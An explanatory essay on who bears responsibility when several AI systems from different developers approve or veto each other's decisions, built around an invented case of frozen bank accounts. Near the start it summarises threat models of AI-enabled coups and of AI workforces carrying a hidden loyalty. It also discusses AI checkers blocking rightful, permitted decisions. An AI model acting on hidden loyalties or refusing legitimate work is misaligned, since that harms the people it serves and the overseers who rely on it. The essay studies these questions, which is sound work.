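# Who answers when several AI systems check each other: responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands

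## Several AI systems that check each other, and the question of who answers

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would send important decisions through several AI systems instead of one. Different developers would train the systems, which would follow different values or rules, and each system could stop what the others would let through. A checker here is an AI system that approves or blocks what another system proposes. The hope is that separate systems would catch each other's errors and limit abuse, much as auditors and second chambers of parliament do among people. But when a wrongful decision passes every checker, or a checker blocks a rightful one, it is unclear whether the one who has to answer for the result is a system, the developer that trained it, the operator who ran it, the institution that relied on it, or nobody.

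### Why spread the power to refuse

The case for the arrangement starts from the fact that tyrants need soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them, and enough citizens to comply. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic argues that an illegitimate seizure of power becomes difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to help, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. The company therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

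*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and civil servants and make strikes useless. An entire AI workforce might be derived from a few systems with a hidden loyalty. Among other safeguards, the report recommends that governments buy military and other critical AI from several independent providers, so that a plotter would at least have to corrupt each provider's systems separately. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and probably prevented something worse. It suggests work on rules that would require several parties to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and on AI systems that scrutinise the records other AI systems leave.

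Anthropic's instruction concerns a single developer's model, and Forethought's advice on purchasing concerns who supplies the systems. Together, they suggest using systems from several developers, each able to refuse. This might not restore the check that is lost when AI replaces people who could refuse. Three systems are far fewer than the soldiers in a conscript army, their developers may have trained them on similar text, and a government that dislikes a refusal can buy a different checker. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some would be hard for the leader to remove alone.

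Other writers borrow more directly from constitutional law. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI, which they count as a fourth actor in society without claiming that it is a person. They also complain that private law lets firms deploy AI at scale without a clear account of who is responsible when AI in effect decides. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which AI agents write operating rules as programs on a public blockchain, ordinary software executes the rules, and humans adjudicate. Every agent has a human owner on record, who is responsible for it and receives the rewards and the sanctions.

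### What exists so far

Some deployed products already have one company's model review another's. Copilot CLI, GitHub's programming assistant, includes a critic called the rubber duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the product picks a critic that contrasts with the model doing the work, because a different model is less likely to share its blind spots. The critic sorts its findings by severity, and the most serious category is called "blocking issues", but the critic cannot block anything. It can read the code but not change it, and the main agent decides what to do with the feedback. In May 2026, GitHub extended the review to run in both directions: a GPT model from OpenAI criticises Claude's work, and Claude criticises GPT's, though users had to switch on experimental features to use the Claude critic (GitHub, 2026).

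Microsoft gives the second model a larger role. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on a Microsoft product blog (gauravanand, 2026), describes Critique, a feature of an agent that compiles research reports. One model plans, searches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft and improves it before the user sees it. Microsoft's head of design told GeekWire that GPT drafts and Claude reviews. In a companion feature, Council, two models each write a complete report and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than the single-model version of the same agent. Microsoft ran that test itself, and the grader was an OpenAI model, from the same family as the drafter. Even if the gain is real, it concerns the quality of reports and does not show that a second model would stop a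 wrongful act. Microsoft (2026) still listed Critique as in development in August 2026, although customers in its Frontier programme could already use it.

In these products, one company assigns all the roles, and the second model advises or edits but has no veto. The companies want a second model because it makes different mistakes; they do not say they want it because it has different values. In most research designs, too, a single party assigns all the roles. Ruan and Zhang compare ten earlier experimental systems, with 2 to 1,024 agents, and find that in each one a single party owns all the agents. Their own design allows for many owners, and they test it with 50 to 1,000 agents in an artificial economy. The design comes from a foundation that promotes its own blockchain platform, and Ruan (2026) warns that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a longer account of the same idea, has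 not been peer reviewed.

Neither the product pages nor Forethought's policy article documents a government whose decisions require approval from AI systems with different values or rules. That is weak evidence that none exists, since Forethought notes that the most sensitive government work is often classified. The article does mention reported use of a single developer's model, Claude, in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting during fighting with Iran.

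### An invented case: the frozen accounts

Suppose a ministry may freeze the bank accounts on a list only if three AI systems from three developers approve. System A proposes the list. System B checks whether the law permits the freezes. System C checks whether they would unacceptably harm people's rights. An official operates the systems, gives them the case files and sends an approved list to the banks. The official cannot override a refusal.

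The arrangement can fail in two ways. First, a wrongful freeze can pass all three systems, leaving people who have broken no law unable to pay their rent or their employees. Second, a checker can block a lawful freeze that system A proposed on a fraud ring, and the ring's victims lose their savings.

Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. Suppose B and C each approve one wrongful list in ten and block one rightful list in ten, and their errors are independent. The probability that both approve a wrongful list is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The probability that at least one blocks a rightful list is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A second checker thus makes failure one ten times rarer and failure two almost twice as common. It offers less protection if the two systems tend to err on the same lists, and none if their errors match perfectly. Anthropic warns in its guidance to Claude against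 treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and here blocking a rightful list can harm the fraud ring's victims.

Suppose an inquiry follows failure one. A's developer points out that its system only proposed a list, which two other systems had to approve. B's developer replies that B checks legality and that C was supposed to check for harm to rights. C's developer answers that C relied on A for the facts of each case. The official followed the rules. The ministry says that it bought three independent safeguards when the law might have let it buy one. Each excuse is partly true, and each depends on the division of labour that was supposed to make the decision safer.

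### Too many candidates, or none

Anthropic's constitution uses the phrase "many hands" hopefully, but in political theory "the problem of many hands" has named a difficulty since Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by what that official caused and willed. He returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014).

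Part of Thompson's difficulty is that outsiders rarely know who said what in which meeting. AI systems could improve on people here, because they can leave complete records. But investigators might know every output of A, B and C, and every key the official pressed, and still not know whom to blame, because each contribution was small, or reasonable given the others.

A responsibility gap arises when it seems fitting to blame someone for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for blame because an AI system made the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an argument about machines that learn. One official and one AI system are enough to produce such a gap, whereas the problem of many hands requires many people and can arise without any machine. The ministry may face both problems, because there are many people to consider among the developers' staff and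 in the ministry, and the three systems that gave the decisive answers may not be the sort of thing that anyone can blame.

### Causing, blaming, answering, paying

Much confusion about such cases comes from the word "responsible", which covers at least four relations between a party and a harm.

A party may simply have caused the harm or contributed to it. B's approval helped cause the wrongful freeze, because a refusal would have stopped it. Causing harm in this sense doesn't by itself call for resentment, just as people don't resent lightning for starting a fire.

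A party is to blame if resentment or indignation towards it would be fitting, and causal contribution does not settle whether a party is to blame. The philosophy paper *Being implicated* describes a case in which a normally reliable source wrongly tells a large group of people that a boat-paint solvent is harmless. They pour enough of it into a lake to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that the solvent is toxic, pours in a little of his own. His share is part of what kills the fish, but they would have died without it. On the paper's account, it is fitting to be indignant with Adam for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish, because the others did nothing culpable.

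The case fits failure two better than failure one, where every approval made a difference. But suppose that both checkers block the freeze on the fraud ring, C because a normally reliable registry gave it false data and B because its developer knowingly shipped a faulty version. Either refusal alone would have stopped the freeze. The reasoning of the lake case then implies, uncomfortably for the victims, that one may be indignant with B's developer over the faulty version but not over the lost savings.

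Having more contributors does not always mean less blame for each. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* describes two independent assassins who both shoot a mayor, each with a bullet that would have killed her on its own. Each is fully responsible for her death. On this view, one person's responsibility does not shrink just because others are also responsible, although people often treat it as if it did. If all three developers had been reckless, all three could be fully to blame for the wrongful freeze.

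Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. A minister may owe parliament an account of the freeze even if the minister did nothing wrong. Giving that account requires the facts, and the division of labour can make them hard to obtain. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain data. Under such a contract, B's developer could not say why B approved a particular list. Forethought proposes logging government use of AI comprehensively and treating the logs as official records.

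Liability, finally, is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. It need not follow moral blame. A legislature could require the ministry to compensate everyone whose account it wrongly froze, without asking whether anyone was at fault. The ownership chain in Ruan and Zhang's design fits this sense of responsibility best. It guarantees that a human being will bear any sanction, which is worth having, but an owner who took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay despite not being to blame.

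### When blame is fitting

Philosophers usually make blame depend on moral agency, control and knowledge.

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. Adults normally have it and infants do not. Whether any AI system has it is in dispute. Anthropic's own language suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that Claude does, since the company wants Claude to use good judgment to avoid being morally responsible for outputs whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, remarks that the company treats refusal as a kind of conscientious objection, a framework that people reserve for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Whether the comparison holds affects who can be blamed. A human clerk who could have refused an unlawful order but did not may be to blame. If B and C are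 not moral agents, the ministry has given the power to refuse to systems that no one can blame for failing to use it.

Control requires that the party could have made a relevant difference. Developers had control during training, perhaps a year before the freeze and without knowing about the case. The ministry controlled whether to adopt the arrangement. How closely a person must be tied to the outcome is contested. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* compares seven simple criteria. Under one, only people who causally contributed to the outcome can be blamed. Another excludes anyone who promoted its avoidance. An official who argued hard against the list, and then sent it to the banks anyway, meets the causal criterion but could arguably escape blame under the other.

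The knowledge condition excuses people who did not know that their action would bring about a bad outcome, but *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* states that the excuse holds only if they also could not have known. This second requirement matters most for the ministry. Each additional approval gives the official a better reason to believe that the list is sound, and therefore a better excuse if it is not. But an institution that never tested whether its checkers make the same mistakes could have known more than it did.

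Developers can similarly rely on each other. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as if it were "the last line of defense" against misuse, since the company and its operators can maintain their own safeguards. That seems sensible for a single model, because a model that assumed otherwise would refuse far too much. But if three developers train three checkers on that assumption, each checker may let a doubtful list through because it expects the other two to catch any problem. Anthropic's guidance also holds that a person who gives Claude false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm, so a ministry that put false records in the case files would be at least partly responsible for the harm that followed.

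## Arguments over whether AI decisions leave anyone to blame

If only a moral agent with control and knowledge can be to blame, some of the harm that AI systems do may have nobody behind it who qualifies. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued this about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made the case about autonomous weapons. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

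1. A person is to blame for a harm only if that person controlled what caused it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning system will do in a particular case.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame either.
4. So when such a system does harm in a particular case, nobody is to blame.

The absence of anyone to blame is a responsibility gap only if it also seems fitting to blame someone. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that if a storm destroys a house after everyone took reasonable precautions, there is no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame. He adds that a gap can be partial, since some people may deserve a little blame, but much less than seems fitting for the harm.

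### How programmers lose control

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The operating manual, whether written or merely understood, sets the boundary between the operator's responsibility and the manufacturer's. By specifying what the machine will do, the manufacturer transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator.

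Learning machines complicate this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and that it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

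Matthias thinks programmers lose control by degrees. A conventional programmer can inspect and correct every line of code. Someone who trains a neural network can only test it, because it contains no list of what it has learned. If the system also learns by trial and error while in use, its creator must permit errors. A human supervisor can't always help, since some machines work too fast and others have information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias does not consider it realistic for society to give up such machines.

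The ministry's three systems would fit only part of this description. If their developers stopped training them before delivery, then unlike the lifts, they do not change while in use. Researchers have also learned since 2004 to read some of the information inside neural networks, though not nearly enough to predict what system B will conclude from a given case file. Matthias's point about testing therefore still holds, and it is enough to support his second premise.

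Sparrow wrote about the "killer robot", which Lauwaert and Oimann describe in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* as a weapon designed to kill without human intervention. Da Silva reports the worry that the weapon's decisions don't fully belong to either soldiers or developers. People feel much more strongly that somebody must be to blame in this case than when a lift is late.

Da Silva also reports a test from the philosopher Himmelreich, who holds that a responsibility gap exists exactly when an entity that can act, but is not a moral agent, does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. By this test, only some wrongful freezes raise Matthias's problem. If the case files contained forgeries that would have fooled any careful lawyer, a human lawyer in B's place would have an excuse, so B's approval creates no gap.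 If B misread a plain legal provision, a lawyer who did the same would be to blame, so there may be a gap.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow saw only part of the difficulty. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** people act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably predict or prevent the outcome.
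- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own conduct to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain a decision to a body, such as a parliament, that may question and judge them.
- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use AI do not see their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

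The wrongful freeze can create all four gaps. If the excuses that the three developers and the ministry gave the inquiry are valid, there is a gap in culpability. The official can tell a man who cannot pay his rent which systems approved the list, but not why, which is a gap in moral accountability. The minister has the same problem before parliament, which is a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from officials to technical staff, often in private companies, whose work the public can't easily examine. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. A ministry with three suppliers has to deal with the trade secrets of each. If each developer left the hard cases to the others' checks, a gap in active responsibility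 had already opened before the freeze.

The culpability gap is narrower when a checker blocks the freeze on the fraud ring, because the ministry knew that its checkers would sometimes refuse rightful lists and still chose to give the official no way to override them. But the public accountability gap may be wider. Someone whose account is frozen will find out and can complain, whereas the ring's victims may never learn that system A proposed a freeze, in which case nobody will ask parliament to look into the refusal. Whether there is a gap in moral accountability depends largely on whether the checker gave a reason that the official can pass on.

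Da Silva objects that grouping these problems together invites confusion, since a solution to one may not solve the others. Better explanations might satisfy parliament and still leave nobody to blame. He is right about the remedies, and an inquiry could also find a culpable manager without learning why the list passed. Most of the philosophical dispute, though, has been about culpability.

### Control over a decision and control over a risk

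The obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the system, and people can be to blame for running a risk even if they could not predict the outcome. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is to blame, even without knowing beforehand which pedestrian the car would hit or whether it would hit anyone.

Matthias anticipates part of this. He concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings, but calls that a different point. He also says that statistics do not answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance guarantees nothing about any one lift. This seems to dismiss statistics too quickly. Recklessness depends on risk, and the ministry can learn from an error rate how great a risk it is imposing, even if it cannot tell which list will go wrong.

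The reply succeeds when the institution was careless. If the ministry never tested its checkers, it is to blame for relying on them, and on many views also for the harm that follows. But if it tested them thoroughly, found that one wrongful list in a hundred would pass, and had no better alternative, then it ran a justified risk. A family on a wrongful list that passed has nobody to blame. Matthias's argument therefore still holds in cases where everyone was careful.

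Simpson and Müller argue that it can be acceptable for no one to be to blame when AI fails. They compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took proper care, a risk that society accepts. They would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas what it involves for AI is the question in dispute.

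In the ministry's case, a second checker makes account holders safer but fraud victims less safe, as the earlier arithmetic showed. No number of checkers minimises the risk to everyone, so somebody in the ministry has to decide whose risk matters more and defend that decision.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs presses those who worry about gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they are bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps are bad because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the injured may feel helpless or look for a scapegoat. But a law that made the ministry pay for every wrongful freeze would restore the incentive to be careful and the compensation without blaming anyone. The injured person would still justifiably feel wronged and have nobody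 to blame, and opinions differ on how bad that is.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, doubt that the idea of a responsibility gap is coherent, and propose to speak of "control gaps" instead. Their view has some appeal, because if everybody has a good excuse, blame is not fitting, and so nothing is missing. Defenders of the gap must say that blame only seems fitting, and then explain why anybody should trust that appearance. Their best reply is probably Himmelreich's comparison with a human decision-maker, on which the person on the list has suffered something that would have been a culpable wrong if a lawyer had done it.

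John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option does some moral wrong. Handing such a choice to a machine may spare people the guilt of making it. System C might face a choice of this kind if a freeze would save the victims' remaining money but leave a few hundred innocent employees unpaid. Most wrongful freezes, however, are mistakes made when a better decision was available, so the argument does not cover them. It is also an awkward argument for a ministry to use in its own defence, because the official gets the relief while the person left without a bank account suffers the harm.

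### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) accepts that AI creates a serious problem but thinks the problem is an abundance of responsibility. He means responsibility in the sense of answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

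Kiener models his argument on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the child's parents a second time. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people owe after such accidents, but admits that his argument is not conclusive proof.

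In the ministry, far more people are in the driver's position. The wrongful freeze needed all three approvals, so on Kiener's view the people behind each system are answerable for it, along with those at the ministry who set up the arrangement. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, or whom the victims should approach first, but the duty remains even if the contribution was small or others also contributed.

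Kiener's account also helps the victims of the fraud ring. By the reasoning in the lake case, nobody may be to blame for the lost savings when both checkers block the freeze, because either refusal would have been enough. Kiener holds the people behind both refusals fully answerable, like the mayor's two assassins. But suppose the official consults B first and stops when B refuses, so C never sees the list. Kiener then treats C as a mere backup, even if it would certainly have refused too, and C's developer owes the victims nothing. Which people the victims may question would then depend on the order of the checks, which the ministry may have chosen to save a few minutes of computing.

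Kiener also sets aside the hard question of responsibility for omissions. This hardly matters in the ministry, because each system has to approve the decision. It would matter a lot if a checker acted only to block a decision, because it would then let decisions through by doing nothing.

An abundance of responsible people creates a dilemma, because holding all of them answerable is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer. Someone who declares that he takes responsibility permits others to hold him answerable without injustice.

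Kiener's critics will say that answering is not the same as bearing blame, and that the original gap is still there. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if responsibility is missing and people need it. If there is a fair practice of answering, he doesn't see what blame would add, unless the inquiry uncovers real fault. Daniel Tigard had already defended a related view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to Da Silva, Tigard says that some apparent gaps disappear once people attend to other practices of responsibility, such as giving reasons.

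Buddeberg, however, argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that if nobody understands how an AI reached a conclusion, a human intermediary cannot justify it, and can at best explain why or how people used the system. Kiener would accept that as an answer, since he thinks "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. It may be enough from the lorry driver, but a person whose account the state has frozen wants to know what the state had against her, and expressions of regret will not tell her.

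Another proposal puts repairing harm ahead of explaining it. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, the philosopher Hyungrae Noh draws on theories of agency associated with Luciano Floridi to argue that developers, users and AI systems share a duty to correct harm, even harm that nobody intended or foresaw. This has an obvious appeal for the people on the wrongful list, because the ministry would unfreeze the accounts and the developers would look for the fault without first disputing who was to blame.

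But somebody still has to perform a duty that everyone shares. It is also unclear what the systems' share amounts to, since Noh denies that they understand the moral meaning of what they do. In practice, B's duty to correct its errors looks like its developer's duty to build B so that someone can correct them. Some harm also cannot be repaired. The ministry can unfreeze an account, but it may not be able to recover money that the ring has already spent.

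### Llorca Albareda's reduction

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is always one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency, rather than a new moral problem created by AI. Which of the two it is, he says, depends on what sort of agent one takes an AI system to be.

Llorca Albareda begins with the control condition because he thinks the supposed responsibility gap arises when that condition is not met. He then considers three views of an AI system: it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent. If it cannot bear responsibility, he holds that the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If it can, the gap leads to the question of whether a collective can be responsible.

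If AI systems cannot bear responsibility, then B cannot be blamed in the ministry case, and the remaining candidates are all people: those who collected its training data, those who chose what to reward in training, the sales staff, the ministry's buyers and the official. Each contributed something and each can point to the others. This is the problem of many hands that Thompson described in 1980.

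The step to collective agency is less obvious. A plausible reason for it is that B's judgments come from the work of all these people. If B could be responsible for its judgments, it would resemble a company, whose decisions also come from many people's work and which some philosophers regard as a group agent, responsible in its own right. On that reading, a responsible AI would raise the questions that companies and states already raise.

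Llorca Albareda accepts that AI brings new things to be responsible for, namely the huge bodies of training data and the criteria that developers use in training, and that there are many systems in many places. He also criticizes his own discipline for founding a separate ethics for each new technology, a habit that other writers have called ethical proliferation and that he says makes an old difficulty look new.

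The reduction to many hands does not easily fit a case with only one contributor. Suppose a hobbyist gathers her own data, trains a robot alone in her workshop, and lets it loose in her living room, where it injures a guest. If Matthias is right about control, she has an excuse and there is still a gap. Llorca Albareda could reply that she either took an unreasonable risk, and is to blame, or took a reasonable one, and the injury was an accident. That reply is defensible, but it denies the gap instead of turning it into a problem of many hands. The reduction therefore covers only systems with many contributors, though these include any system that a ministry is likely to buy.

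A second doubt is that no one may know why a neural network produced a particular output. In a large bureaucracy, the relevant facts are often scattered among many people, but an inquiry with enough time and complete records might put them together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a middle position that seems about right. They argue that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, and that AI adds its own opacity.

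### What three checkers add to one

A single AI system already leaves the ministry with an opaque decision and a long list of contributors. Adding two more systems lengthens the list, but does it also create a new kind of responsibility gap?

The best argument for a responsibility gap is that a wrongful list passes only when B and C err together, and neither developer controls how often that happens. Each controls how often its own system errs, but the two may be competitors who never see each other's systems. So neither company designed the relation between their products that causes the harm.

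Someone did combine the two checkers, however. Suppose the ministry gives both of them 1,000 old lists that it knows to be wrongful. If each approves one in ten and their errors are independent, about ten lists should pass both. If 60 pass, the arrangement lets through six times as many wrongful lists as the sales brochures implied. The test does not require looking inside either system. A ministry that skips it is like a buyer who never checks whether two safety devices share a power supply.

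This means the ministry's case, as described, is better understood as the old problem of many hands with more parties than as a new responsibility gap, and there is a fairly clear candidate for blame. An exception is a list unlike anything in the test, such as one a corrupt insider wrote to exploit a weakness both systems share. A test on old lists might not reveal the problem. If so, the argument for a new gap has some force, although the insider is an obvious person to blame.

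Other rules for combining the systems produce other puzzles. Da Silva describes a well-known case in which a three-member committee decides on a pay cut by taking a majority vote on each of three questions. In a version with AI, the systems vote separately on whether the evidence is sound, whether freezing the accounts is lawful, and whether the harm is acceptable. System A rejects only the third point, B only the second, and C only the first. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the ministry freezes the accounts, although each system would have rejected the freeze in a single vote on the whole decision. Requiring every system to approve all three points prevents this. The puzzle also arises without AI, since the members of the original committee were people.

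### Whether a checker could itself be to blame

These arguments all assume that the systems are not moral agents. That is harder to assume about a checker whose developer trained it to hold particular values and explain its refusals than about software that returns a score.

Suppose that C refuses to freeze the fraud ring's accounts and writes that one of them pays the wages of 300 people who have done nothing wrong. An official can understand this reason and argue with it. Matthias himself counts the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked as one thing that people mean by responsibility. The ministry could also check whether the stated reason affected the decision, by removing the employees from the file and asking C again. If C now approves the freeze, and the same thing happens across many files, then C responds to the kind of consideration it cites. Such responsiveness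 to reasons is central to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, which inspired Matthias's own.

This brings C closer to moral agency than a scoring program is, and anyone who thinks that agency consists in responding to reasons should take the result seriously. Others will object that C still lacks what matters. According to BetaNews, Noh says that AI systems lack experience of the world, intentions and an understanding of moral meaning, and that they cannot explain why they act as they do. The test on C's files gives some reason to doubt the last claim but not the others, because a system could track employees' welfare perfectly without caring about them.

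Another objection is that a developer deliberately gave C its values. Most people would hesitate to blame a man for acting on values that a hypnotist had secretly implanted in him, and C's situation is similar. Parents also shape their children's values, but they cannot test thousands of variants and keep the one they prefer.

Some writers try to assign responsibility without settling what C is. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, tried to avoid the mind-body problem by proposing criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats responsibility as a status that a community confers when doing so solves a practical problem. On this view, a society could hold an AI system culpable and sanction it without deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's motivating example is an AI agent that pays its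 own server bills and keeps running after its owner has died. The ministry's systems have developers who can be identified and located, so there is much less to gain from conferring the status on them.

Which view is right matters a good deal to C's developer, though perhaps less than it might hope. If C is not a moral agent, its values are design features. Matthias's candle example then suggests that publishing those values amounts to supplying an operating manual, and that a ministry that reads it and buys C accepts responsibility for refusals consistent with it. But a manual transfers control because it specifies what the machine will do. Knowing that C gives weight to the livelihoods of innocent employees does not let the ministry predict whether C will refuse this list, so publishing the values transfers only part of the control, and the developer keeps part of the responsibility.

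Even if C is a moral agent and bears some blame for its decision, that would not reduce the developer's blame. The developer can say that C made its own decision, and people do sometimes blame those who acted earlier less when someone else later makes a free choice. But they are less forgiving towards someone who formed the chooser's values, tested the results and sold the chooser to a ministry to make exactly this kind of decision. Training C on stated values also made its refusals easier to foresee in general outline, so the developer has a weaker excuse than the manufacturer of the lifts.

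## How blame could reach developers, operators and institutions

Whatever C is, people trained, bought and ran it, and an inquiry can examine what each of them caused and whether they could have acted otherwise. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) builds on two criteria that Thompson proposed for public officials in 1980. An official is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were among its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion only sets a threshold, but ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so two people who both helped to cause a wrongful freeze may deserve very different amounts of blame.

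### The excuses officials give

One of the common excuses Thompson rejects is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in organisations, because one employee can easily replace another. Suppose the ministry's head of procurement knew that B's developer had never tested its system on fraud cases, but signed the contract anyway, and that her deputy would have signed if she had refused. Thompson argues that if this excuses her, it also excuses the deputy and everyone else who might have signed, leaving nobody responsible. He therefore uses a modified causal test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Her signature therefore counts as a cause even though her deputy would have signed.

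Another excuse is "I only advised". Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, notes that people commonly hold the official who made a decision responsible and let the adviser off, unless the adviser deceived the official or did something similar. He criticises three arguments for this view, one about what the adviser caused, one about what the adviser intended, and one about what an adviser's role is. He says each treats one feature of the relationship as the only test of responsibility.

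A's developer could use all three arguments by telling the inquiry that A merely proposed the list. But the proposal was a cause of the harm, because without it B and C would have had nothing to approve. The developer did not intend the harm, but careless people seldom intend the harm they cause. The argument from role is the best of the three, but it is weaker when the names go to two systems that approve most of what they receive than when they go to a minister who will think about each one.

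Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson holds that ignorance is no excuse if mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the official could not have foreseen the particular one. An oil executive should expect that a drilling crew with strong incentives to finish quickly may neglect safety. The minister could not have known that B would misread one provision in one case file. But if the ministry pays B's developer for each list it processes, the minister should likewise expect the developer to care more about speed than about difficult cases.

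When officials say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they did not choose the options they had. Thompson compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Such an official still chooses between the options and is responsible for that choice. Parliament may oblige the minister to freeze suspects' accounts within two days, which leaves little alternative to using software. But the minister could still let everyone on a list withdraw enough money for rent and food.

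Thompson thinks that even after an inquiry has rejected these excuses and blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm an organisation does may exceed what its members deserve blame for. The philosophers Braham and van Hees describe a related difficulty, "fragmented responsibility", in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. A's developer might be to blame for confusing two people with the same name, B's developer for a misread statute, and the ministry for a telephone line that nobody answered. A man who lost his flat could then blame each of them for something, but none of them for the whole eviction. Thompson advises inquiries to describe outcomes precisely, because that makes it easier to find someone responsible, but doing so also divides the man's complaint into smaller pieces.

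### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make it less likely that anyone will step forward to answer for a harm, even when someone is to blame. She identified four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. No single person makes all the decisions in a software company, and separate teams write separate parts of a program. Programs also depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. Machine learning adds another layer, because companies adapt general-purpose models that other companies have trained. If B's and C's developers both started from the same model, the ministry has a fourth supplier that it may never have heard of. Cooper and colleagues think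 tracing harm through such layers is a solvable technical problem.

"Bugs" are the second barrier. Programmers often describe software errors as natural hazards, and in 1996 one could dismiss much of this talk as a way to dodge blame. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, since even a well-made statistical system makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe individual misdiagnoses as expected, and if accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug instead of admitting negligence. The ministry could make such excuses harder to use by writing an expected error rate into each contract. B's developer could still excuse a single wrongful approval, but would have to explain an error rate three times the promised one.

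The third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. With three systems, a developer can also blame a competitor's product. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies use licences to disclaim responsibility for what they sell. Such licence terms discourage companies from coming forward, however far courts accept them.

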